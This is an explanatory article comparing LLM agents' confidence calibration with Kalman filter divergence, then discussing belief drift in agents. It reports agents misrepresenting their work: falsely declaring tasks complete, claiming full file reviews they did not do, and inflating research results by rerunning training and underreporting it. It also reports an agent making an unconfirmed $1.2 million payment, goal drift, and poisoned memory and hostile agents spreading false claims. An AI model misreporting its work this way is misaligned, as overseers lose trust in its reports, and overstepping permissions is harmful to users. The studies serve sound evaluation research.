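Li, Yu and colleagues had agents report confidence at every step of much longer tasks. They used five models with downloadable weights, from 27 billion to about a trillion parameters, because calculating perplexity requires token probabilities that other developers don't release. The agents could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, which requires persistent searching for obscure facts; its Chinese counterpart; and the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, and another language model compared the answers with the correct ones.

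Halfway through their runs, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Both times, the ECE almost exactly equaled the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if confidence was either too high or correct in every bin.

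Discrimination, measured by average AUROC, changed much more. No signal was above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. The final stated confidence reached 0.85. A trained classifier that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any stage.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the late rise to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 times per run. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence drifted down from 70% on the first search to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 85% and later 95% once it had found a candidate. The early estimates were about lines of search that the agent abandoned, so they carried little information about the final answer.

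Question difficulty could also explain this pattern, since agents change direction more often on harder questions and might judge them less well. To test this, the study grouped BrowseComp questions by how often GLM-4.7 had solved them. AUROC rose after the last change of direction in every group, including from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the rise, but this comparison can't show that changes of direction caused it.

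The 77% figure needs careful interpretation because the prompt asked how likely the current step was to produce valuable information, while the study compared the answers with success on the whole task. An agent could be right that most of its searches would be useful and still fail to answer the question. With two other versions of the prompt, which asked about the final answer, discrimination was again weak early and rose sharply at the end. That check covered one model and two sets of questions, and it examined discrimination, not the size of the overconfidence.

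Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to give a calibrated figure for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that must complete two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if both steps need heads on the same coin toss, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the task never succeeds.

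### When an estimate is most informative

The two experiments' results on timing seem to conflict. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the work distinguished success from failure slightly better than those made after an ordinary review, while Li, Yu and colleagues found that the final estimate was far better than any earlier one. Li, Yu and colleagues had much more data, and the late improvement appeared in all 15 combinations of model and question set.

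The experiments also differ in who makes the estimate. In the web research experiment, the agent doing the work rated its own progress and could draw on its whole history. In the coding experiment, a separate agent gave the final rating after seeing the patch but not the work behind it. The evidence available at the end can also be stronger in web research, where a page may match every clue in the question. Someone who reads a patch without running it can judge little more than whether it looks right.

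Li, Yu and colleagues also tested three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The agents' own confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. The halfway figures were higher than in web research, possibly because commands leave lasting changes in files and the agents changed direction less often. The final figures are well above any in the coding experiment, so the type of task probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, and the separate reviewer's limited view may be part of the reason. Settling this would require the working agent and a read-only reviewer to rate the same patches.

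Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Combining the confidence readings from all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. They recommend calculating calibration error separately at each checkpoint, though later checkpoints cover fewer tasks, and a different mix of them, because the short runs have already ended.

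### Search tools and code tools

The tools an agent uses may affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one answering from memory, one prompted to use a tool, and one using the tool after reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. They measured each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower confidence is better.

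| Tool | Question set | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search | HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code | MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat having searched as a reason for confidence.

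The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search questions were about general knowledge and the code questions about mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. The experiment also didn't vary how misleading the search results were. The measure leaves out correct answers, which search made much more common. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% when answering from memory to 43.1% with search after training. Search could therefore raise confidence in wrong answers and still bring overall confidence closer to the overall success rate. The agents that ran code were still far too confident, with almost 90% confidence in their wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues later trained agents to state their confidence more accurately, but only with models of three to seven billion parameters, so the effect of tools on much larger models is unknown.

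### Differences between models

Agents can also estimate their chances of success from the task description alone. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to do this for 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. The overestimate appeared to be shrinking in newer, more capable Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

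*Blind Spots* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on longer command-line tasks. On the easier of two task sets, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. On the harder set, the models' predictions fell by less than their actual success did, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results for leading models from the second half of 2026. Sánchez built a synthetic folder of financial documents and wrote 41 questions that required combining facts from several of them. One model from each of six companies answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and count only answers that came with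 a stated confidence.

| Model | Documents available | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant ones only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant ones only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Fable 5 | Full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol assigned a confidence of 90% or more to all 123 of its answers. Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, and its accuracy roughly matched its confidence for answers at 90% or more. It was overconfident mostly between 80% and 89%, where about 65% of its answers were correct.

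These gaps are much smaller than those in the coding experiment, but this doesn't show that newer models estimate their own accuracy better, because the questions were easier for them. A model that always reported 98% confidence would be 15 points too high where it was right 83% of the time, and 63 points too high where it succeeded on 35% of tasks. The results also depend partly on how strict the grading is. With the full folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had confidence of 80% or more, but the figure fell to about half under a revised grading.

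### Claims of success in agents' reports

In everyday use, an operator often sees only a message that the task is done, without a probability. That message is also a kind of estimate, and an evaluator can compare it with the outcome.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with their results on websites altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Because these agents declared completion almost every time, their declarations couldn't be used to tell successful runs from failed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those runs had also failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to a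 shop, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and finished without checking the order's status.

An agent's report can also misstate the work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review every file in a set. The test included eight leading models running in their developers' own command-line tools, so it was closer to everyday use than most tests. The agents left files unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

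Research results are harder to check than a list of files. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to each invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the extra time its method took and excluding improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

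Both agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and this let them report a lucky result. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the true mean, even if the method does nothing. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed from earlier work.

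The transcripts show both agents recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. At least some of the overstatement therefore arose because the agents did not fully report what they had recognised. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The test covered a single research problem and did not require the agents to give probabilities, so it can't show how well calibrated those probabilities would have been.

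### Whether calibration measured in tests holds in use

All the calibration figures above come from tests. An operator can rely on them only if confidence relates to success in the same way on the tasks the agent will actually receive. It might not, for example, if the agent succeeds more or less often than it did in the tests. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such a change is known to alter what a given confidence means.

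Agent D in the earlier table, for example, reports 80% confidence on four fifths of its successes and one fifth of its failures. Half of its tasks succeed in the test, so 80% is correct. Suppose only 20 tasks in 100 succeed in use, but the agent still distinguishes successes from failures equally well. It will report 80% confidence on 16 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures, so only half of those 32 tasks will succeed. Its AUROC is still 0.8, but its confidence on those tasks is now 30 points too high.

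*SCOPE* (2026) found this kind of failure in language models that judge which of two answers is better. It set a confidence threshold meant to keep errors among the accepted judgments to 10%. When the threshold was set on easy comparisons and applied to harder ones, the error rate was as high as 20%. When it was set on harder comparisons and applied to easier ones, it was too cautious, with error rates between 3.5% and 6.7%. It worked as intended when the two sets were similarly difficult.

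*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, which also improved their calibration on science and general knowledge questions. These were single questions, though, not long tasks with tools. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers often introduce new models without measuring calibration, although most current benchmarks already provide the two things needed to calculate it, a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each example.

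*SCOPE* recommends setting the threshold on data from the intended use wherever possible. NASA could make a comparable check on its Aqua and Aura satellites because later tracking data showed where they had been. For a coding agent, an operator would have to find out whether a sample of its real patches worked, counting faults that appear only after the code has been running for some time.

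## Divergence: how a filter becomes certain and wrong

Some overconfident filters understate their errors by a steady factor. In others, the error keeps growing while the reported uncertainty stays small, which navigation engineers call divergence. A diverging filter gives less and less weight to the measurements that could correct it, so its estimates get worse the longer it runs.

Each measurement reduces the filter's variance, P, and with it the gain, so the next measurement moves the estimate less. This is correct as long as the error is shrinking too, since a navigator with a hundred good position fixes shouldn't let the next one change much. The filter can diverge when P shrinks but the error doesn't. According to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of how forecasters combine models with observations, a filter may start to ignore observations once its predictions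 have a far smaller reported variance than the measurements. The estimate then moves away from the true signal, and the filter can no longer bring it back.

The review also explains why some filters are less prone to divergence. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow during each forecast, and a filter that models this growth increases P between measurements. If the designer assumes that the estimated quantity is constant, nothing in the filter increases P.

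### A constant that drifts

Suppose a Kalman filter estimates a sensor's offset. The designer assumes the offset never changes and sets the process noise to zero. Each measurement has a variance of 1, and the filter starts with no information. After n measurements, the estimate is the mean of all the readings, and the estimate's variance and the gain are both 1/n.

In fact, the offset rises by 0.1 at every step. The table shows the result, leaving out random measurement noise.

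| Measurements | Gain | Reported standard deviation | Actual error | Error divided by reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 49.5 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 19.95 | 399 |

After 100 measurements, the offset is 10, but the average of the readings is 5.05. The error is 4.95, nearly 50 times what the filter reports. The reported figure covers only the error from measurement noise, which would add about 0.1. The filter's average NEES would be about 2,450 instead of 1.

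The next reading is 10.1, which exceeds the prediction by 5.05, about five times the expected spread. With a gain of 1/101, it raises the estimate by 0.05, while the offset has risen by 0.1. The gain falls as fast as the innovation grows, so the estimate moves half as far as the offset at every step. The reported variance, which doesn't depend on the readings, falls from 1/100 to 1/101. The latest reading alone would have a typical error of only 1, so discarding all the others would give a better estimate.

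Anyone watching the innovations in this example would eventually notice the problem, but a slower drift is harder to see. If the offset rises by 0.01 per step, the error after 100 measurements is about 0.5, five times the reported standard deviation. Yet the innovations are then shifted from zero by only about half their expected spread on average, and random noise would easily hide that shift in any single reading.

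### True and apparent divergence

*Divergence in the Kalman Filter* (Schlee, Standish and Toda, 1967) described the problem in satellite navigation. Engineers still cite it, for example in *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (2025), which is about groups of satellites that work together.

Filters that track satellites are prone to divergence because a small error in a modelled force acts continuously. *Applied Optimal Estimation*, a 1974 textbook edited by Arthur Gelb, reports a simulation by Andrew Jazwinski in which a filter estimated a satellite's altitude and rate of climb. The satellite moved between 8 and 34 Earth radii, and the filter received a noisy altitude measurement every six minutes. A modelling error of 0.075% in the strength of the Earth's gravity was enough to make an ordinary Kalman filter diverge quickly.

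Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, distinguished "true" from "apparent" divergence. In true divergence, the errors eventually grow without limit. In apparent divergence, they stay bounded but settle at a higher level than the filter's covariance predicts. Fitzgerald demonstrated both with a simple single-state system, then used an orbital navigation problem to show divergence and how to eliminate it.

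The drifting offset is a case of true divergence, which *Applied Optimal Estimation* illustrates with the same set-up, a constant that is really a ramp. A small change to the filter turns it into apparent divergence. If the designer assumes process noise with a variance of 0.01, the gain stops falling at about 0.095 and the filter reports a standard deviation of about 0.31. The estimate then stays about 0.95 behind the offset, three times the reported figure. The assumed noise corresponds to typical movements of 0.1 per step, exactly as far as the offset moves. But the filter models these movements as random and partly cancelling, whereas the offset always moves in the same direction.

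Whether the error stays bounded depends on how quickly the filter removes old errors. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived an equation for the actual error covariance of a filter whose motion model and noise settings are both wrong. Price stated the conditions for a bounded covariance in terms of stability, or whether an existing error dies away when nothing adds to it. With a constant gain of 0.095, an old error halves in seven measurements. In the filter without process noise, an error present after 100 measurements takes another 100 to halve, and one present after 10,000 takes another 10,000, which is too slow to offset the new errors.

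Modelling the drift removes this error, but a similar one can replace it. An exercise in *Applied Optimal Estimation* considers a filter that estimates both a quantity and its rate of change. If the rate is constant, both estimates converge on the correct values and the gain falls to zero. If the rate varies slightly at random and the designer hasn't allowed for this, the variance of the error in the quantity eventually grows with the cube of time. Fitzgerald also found that increasing the assumed process noise corrects divergence in only some cases.

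Rounding errors can cause divergence even when the model is right, and they were a serious problem on the small computers of the time. The equation for P doesn't account for rounding, so the computed P tends to be too small. It can even imply a negative variance for some combination of the states, which is meaningless. In the textbook's example, a 28-bit computer ran the filter for 20 orbits of a satellite in a circular orbit at 150 nautical miles. With ordinary rounding, the error reached 32,000 feet (almost 10 km). A modified filter that gave extra weight to the latest measurement kept the error to 153 feet. The measurements therefore contained the necessary information, but the ordinary filter gave them too little weight.

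Engineers don't all use the same test for divergence. In the Navy study of robust filters described earlier, Walsh compared each filter with an ordinary Kalman filter under the same conditions. A robust filter counted as diverged if, at any time after the initial settling period, its squared error exceeded the Kalman filter's largest squared error at that same time across all runs. This test detects very large errors but doesn't take into account the filter's own estimate of its error, though Walsh links divergence to filters that underestimate their errors.

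### Precise measurements and poor predictions

An extended Kalman filter can also become badly overconfident in a single step when it receives a very precise measurement while its prediction is poor.

In one dimension, the rule for the corrected variance, (1 − K)P, works out as

P⁺ = PR / (P + R).

If the prediction's variance, P, is much larger than the measurement's, R, the result is approximately R. Carpenter and D’Souza derive the same result for several states,

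HP⁺Hᵀ = HPHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹R ≈ R,

where the matrix H converts small changes in the state into changes in the measurement. For a linear measurement, this is correct. A navigator who has only a vague idea of a distance and then measures it to within 10 cm should report an uncertainty of about 10 cm.

With a nonlinear measurement, the extended filter's straight-line approximation adds an error. If that error has variance B, the innovation's variance is P + R + B, and the corrected variance should be about R + B. The extended filter leaves out B and reports R. B is likely to be larger when the prediction is worse, because the true state may lie further from the point where the filter made the approximation.

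*On Underweighting Lidar Measurements* (Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop, 2009) works through a case with two spacecraft 1 km apart. One of them switches on a lidar, which measures distance with a laser and has a typical error of 0.1 m, so the measurement variance R is 0.01 square metres. Until then, the filter's estimate of relative position comes only from satellite navigation and a ground update, which together give a variance of 500 square metres along each axis, or a standard deviation of about 22 m.

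The straight-line approximation includes only the spacecraft's separation along the line between them, which mainly determines the distance. If the other spacecraft is 22 m to one side of where the filter places it, the distance is greater by 22²/(2 × 1,000), or about 0.25 m, which is more than twice the lidar's typical error. For both sideways directions together, the variance of this effect is 0.25 square metres, 25 times R.

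The extended filter reports a variance of about 0.01 square metres along the line between the spacecraft, which is a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A second-order filter, which accounts for the curvature, gives about 0.26 square metres, so the right standard deviation is about 0.5 m. The extended filter's actual errors are larger still, about 0.7 m, because sideways displacements always increase the distance and the filter doesn't subtract their average effect.

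Carpenter and D'Souza stress that this collapse requires strong nonlinearity, and that a good prediction largely prevents it. If the filter's uncertainty in relative position had been 2 m along each axis, B would have been 0.000016 square metres, and ignoring it would have done no harm.

Engineers have known about this problem since the 1960s. Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop, in *On Underweighting Nonlinear Measurements*, credit Denham and Pines with showing in 1966 that the straight-line approximation can fail when its error is comparable to the measurement error. Engineers preparing for the Space Shuttle dealt with the same effect in the early 1970s. The covariance fell faster than the actual errors, so the filter ignored new measurements even when they were far from its predictions. The engineers responded by deliberately reducing the gain, a technique called underweighting.

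A simulation in the lidar paper shows what the collapse can lead to. In 100 runs, the lidar lost track of the other spacecraft at a distance of 50 m and provided no measurements for four minutes. When measurements resumed, the filter's reported uncertainty fell quickly, but its errors didn't fall as fast. The next measurement then differed from the prediction by more than five times the predicted spread, so the filter's gate, a rule that discards implausible measurements, rejected it. The filter was left with only its predictions, and its uncertainty grew again. Zanetti and colleagues think the filter would probably have diverged completely without the gate. With underweighting, the filter converged again after the gap.

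### False certainty about heading

Some quantities are unobservable, meaning no amount of data from the available sensors can determine them. A correct filter would never become more certain about such a quantity, but an extended Kalman filter can.

The best-known example comes from simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, in which a vehicle builds a map of its surroundings while using that map to work out where it is. The vehicle might measure the distance and direction of several beacons relative to itself. Rotating the vehicle and all the beacons together would leave every measurement unchanged, so the measurements cannot show which way the vehicle faces relative to a fixed direction such as north.

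Julier and Uhlmann (2001), in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, simulated the simplest case, a stationary vehicle observing one beacon about 120 m away. The filter started with a standard deviation of 5° in the vehicle's heading. The sensor's typical errors were 0.5 m in distance and 1° in direction. No measurement provided any information about the heading, yet by the end of the run its reported variance had fallen to less than 6% of its initial value, or a standard deviation of about 1.2°.

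The filter's straight-line approximations cause this. When the vehicle first observes the beacon, the filter uses the vehicle's heading to place the beacon on the map. A heading error of 5° would put the beacon about 10 m to one side, so the filter records a correlation between the heading error and the error in the beacon's position. This shift is at right angles to the line of sight and wouldn't change the distance, so distance readings should provide no information about the heading.

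However, the first direction reading has an error, perhaps 1°. Later readings correct the beacon's position, and the filter recalculates the line of sight, which is then not quite at right angles to the recorded shift. In the filter's equations, a heading error of 5° now changes the distance by about 0.18 m, so each distance reading appears to provide a little evidence about the heading. The filter adjusts its heading estimate and reduces the variance of that estimate.

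Julier and Uhlmann prove that the vehicle's estimate stays unchanged, as it should, only if the later approximations exactly match the one that first placed the beacon. Noisy measurements make a match unlikely. Increasing the assumed measurement noise doesn't solve the problem, because the mismatch remains at any finite noise level. Movement increases the mismatch. In another simulation, the vehicle jumped to a new position at the tenth step. The filter had the exact displacement, so the jump added no uncertainty, but the filter's reported uncertainty about the heading and the beacon's position then fell sharply.

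Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis (2010) explained the fault more generally. On a flat map, the sensors cannot detect a rotation of the whole map or a shift in either of two directions. A consistent filter should gain no information about these three unobservable quantities. But the extended filter recalculates its approximations around changing estimates, which makes the rotation observable in the system it represents. The filter therefore gains false information about the overall rotation, and so about the heading.

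This fault can take a long time to become visible, so a filter that passes a short test can still fail on a longer journey. In a further simulation by Julier and Uhlmann, a vehicle drove in a circle among five beacons. For the first 3,000 steps, the plotted errors seemed to stabilise within two reported standard deviations, so the filter seemed to be working. Before 5,000 steps, or about 1,000 updates per beacon, the map had become inconsistent. Julier and Uhlmann suggest that other researchers had missed the problem because most published experiments showed only a few hundred steps. The few longer studies had used a compass, which measures heading directly and greatly slows the divergence.

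### Counting the same evidence twice

The Kalman filter's correction assumes that the error in each new measurement is independent of the errors already in the estimate. If two independent position fixes each have a variance of 4 square metres, combining them gives a variance of 2. If the second fix is a copy of the first, the combined estimate still has a variance of 4, but the filter calculates 2, and after ten identical fixes it calculates 0.4.

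Partial correlation also does a lot of damage. Suppose a receiver provides 100 position readings, each with a variance of 4, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5 because a delay in the atmosphere affects them all. A filter that treats the readings as independent reports a variance of 4/100, or 0.04. The actual variance of the average is

4 × (1 + 99 × 0.5) / 100 = 2.02.

The filter reports a standard deviation of 0.2 m when the true figure is about 1.4 m. Further readings would reduce the reported figure towards zero, but the true standard deviation would never fall below about 1.4 m.

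Correlated errors also arise inside a mapping system. A vehicle uses its uncertain position to place a beacon on the map, so the beacon's mapped position contains the vehicle's error. If the vehicle later uses the beacon to correct its position, and the filter treats the two errors as independent, it counts the vehicle's original estimate again as new evidence. Early researchers treated the errors as independent, but in the late 1980s Smith, Self and Cheeseman showed that the filter must track the correlations between the vehicle and all the beacons. Julier and Uhlmann explain that leaving these out makes a filter act as if it had more information than it does, which produces a wrong map and an inconsistent vehicle position. Tracking the correlations prevents this double counting but not the false certainty about heading, which appeared in a filter that tracked all of them.

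Vehicles that share estimates can also become overconfident. Suppose one drone estimates a boat's position with a variance of 4 and sends the estimate to a second drone, which has none of its own and adopts it. If the second drone sends it back and the first combines it with its own estimate as if the two were independent, the reported variance falls to 2, although neither drone has observed the boat again. Tracking the source of every estimate can be impractical in a large network, so engineers sometimes use covariance intersection, a cautious way of combining estimates whose correlation is unknown.

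Neural networks have made correlated errors a current problem in spacecraft navigation. In *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026), a network estimates another spacecraft's orientation from camera images and passes it to a Kalman filter. Consecutive images look much alike, so a network that misreads one may well misread the next. In one example, the filter's errors rose sharply when the network's orientation estimates were off by more than 5° in several consecutive images. The filter treated these estimates as independent measurements and absorbed their errors. It recovered later by tracking visible features and recognising views it had seen before. Its total orientation error stayed below 2° after it converged, so double counting doesn't always lead to lasting divergence. The filter was also overconfident about position along the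 orbit, but this may have had a different cause.

### Information the filter never received

The Kalman correction is easier to follow in terms of information, which is the reciprocal of the variance. For a direct measurement in one dimension,

1/P⁺ = 1/P + 1/R.

In the first cart example, the total information was 1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25, the reciprocal of the reported variance of 0.8. Every measurement adds 1/R, and none can reduce the total. If a measurement carries less information than the equations assume, the total becomes too high and the reported variance too low.

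This happens in every example where the filter's model or approximations were wrong. The filter for the drifting offset adds one unit of information for each of 100 readings, although most of them measured a value the offset no longer has. Its actual squared error of about 24.5 corresponds to a total of only 0.04. The spacecraft filter adds about 100 units for its first lidar reading, but even a filter that allows for the curvature would add only about 4. The stationary vehicle's sensor provides no information about heading, yet the filter's total for the heading rises more than sixteenfold. The filter with 100 correlated position readings computes a total of 25 units when the readings provide about 0.5, and the gap widens with every further reading.

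## Belief drift in AI agents

Belief drift is a change over time in an agent's beliefs, or only in its confidence in them, that its evidence does not warrant. For example, an AI agent can grow surer of something during a long task without learning anything new about it. Similarly, a filter becomes wrongly certain when its equations add information that its measurements did not supply.

A change in an agent's belief counts as drift if the agent's evidence doesn't justify it, whether or not the new belief is true. If a misleading log entry leads a coding agent to suspect the wrong file, the change is justified and isn't drift. If the agent switches to the right file for no reason, it has drifted even though its new belief is true.

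### Drift, justified change and drift in goals

Suppose a coding agent is 80% sure that a fault lies in the login module. It disables the module, the fault persists, and the agent's confidence falls to 5%. The drop is large and sudden, but the agent is right to abandon the hypothesis. If its confidence had stayed at 80%, the agent would have made a serious error without drifting, like a filter that ignores its sensors.

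*KEEPER* (2026) gives an example of both persistent error and drift. An agent's memory placed it in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, when the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. After an observation contradicted both claims, the agent corrected its location. It kept the claim about the pot even after seeing the empty pot several more times, which is a persistent error. Later its memory of the location became wrong again although it hadn't moved, which is drift.

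Persuasion is harder to classify. If a user who knows the code says the login module is fine, that is some evidence. Repeating the claim adds almost no evidence, so an agent that accepts it only after hearing it a third time has drifted. But if the user points out that the agent misread a line, the agent should change its mind, even though it has seen no new file.

An agent's beliefs can also drift when it forgets a constraint. Suppose a user tells an agent not to alter a database, and the instruction later drops out of the agent's context. If the agent then treats alterations as allowed, its belief has changed without any evidence that the user lifted the restriction. If the agent can still state the restriction but breaks it, its belief has not drifted, and the fault is in how it acts on that belief.

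An agent sometimes remembers an instruction but forgets when it applies. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to go ahead without checking during a routine clean-up. The agent writes itself the note "do not ask for confirmation" and later sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The user's instruction justified the belief that confirmation was unnecessary for the clean-up, but not for payments.

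Goal drift is a change in what an agent pursues, and it can happen while the agent's beliefs about its task stay correct. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock-trading job while other messages urged them to favour low emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but newer models hardly did. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Some appeared to identify the correct goal but still failed to pursue it.

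An agent can also lose calibration without drifting, for example when its tasks become harder but it handles evidence as before. Similarly, if a colleague edits a file after the agent has read it, the agent's belief about the file is out of date but hasn't drifted.

### An agent's own notes as evidence

Long tasks can produce more text than a model can process at once, so many agents write notes and reread them later. If an agent treats its own note as new evidence for what it says, it counts the same evidence twice, as a filter does when it treats correlated measurements as independent. This double counting is the closest parallel in agents to filter divergence.

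For example, an agent starts with even odds that a fault is in the login module. It then finds an error message that is four times as likely to appear if the fault is there as if it is elsewhere. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by four, giving odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The agent writes this down. If it later reads the note twice and treats each reading as new evidence, multiplying by four each time, the odds become 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

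The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent then finds separate evidence that favours another module by 8 to 1.

| Times the agent counts the first message | Odds | Confidence | Confidence after the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 89% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

An agent that counted the message once would now think the fault was probably elsewhere, while one that counted it three times would still be 89% sure that the fault was in the login module. The repeated counting makes the second agent hard to correct because, like a filter with a small gain, it adjusts its estimate too little in response to new evidence.

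An agent's uncertainty can be lost when it writes a note to memory. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing designs store each entry as a single definite conclusion, so "the bug is probably in the login module" may become "the bug is in the login module". The paper also describes a "self-reinforcing error", in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and so produces observations that seem to support it. For example, an agent that searches only the login module will find suspicious code only there. The paper proposes storing several possible explanations with probabilities, so that later evidence can raise the probability of one that seemed unlikely at first.

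An agent can also misdiagnose a failure and store the wrong lesson for later attempts. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a task in which the agent may not pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. When the system rejects such a payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and retry. It then starts its next attempt with that advice, which still includes the forbidden payment.

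Belief drift seems to matter in practice. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed an item stored in its memory, and that item was usually wrong. Deleting the item may not be enough, because any lessons the agent has since derived from it remain (*More Memory, Worse Agents*, 2026).

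In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a store of records, some of them false. A model answered questions using a random sample of the records, and each answer was added to the store as a new record. No records were removed. When 90% of the initial records were false, the store tended to end up either mostly true or almost entirely false. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended between those two ranges, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes had been evenly spread.

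The share of false records in an agent's store grows whenever the chance that its next answer is false exceeds that share. That chance depends partly on the model's prior knowledge. In tests with real facts, when every record it read was false, a model repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar facts and 41% for the most familiar. Larger models were also affected. Leading models ended with a mostly false store in 85% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 20 of its runs. Checking new records for consistency before storing them made matters worse, because the check favoured records that agreed with the false majority.

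These figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, since the researchers planted the first false records and mostly used invented facts. The share of runs that ended mostly false also changed by 50 percentage points when the agent retrieved its records by similarity to the question instead of at random.

### Agents that repeat one another

Agents that work in groups can also mistake repetition for confirmation. Five agents that blame the same module provide five pieces of evidence only if they investigated separately. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, perfectly correlated votes count as a single vote.

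*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups whose members all read the same information feed. The groups accepted a rumour more than half the time when they decided by majority vote. A judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) shows the effect of repetition more directly in a meeting-scheduling experiment. Hostile agents falsely claimed on shared message boards that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where other agents had believed the claim, the researchers asked those agents again with different messages removed.

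| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most influential message | 50% |
| The same number as in the last row, chosen at random | 41% |
| Messages selected for their influence on the answer | 2% |

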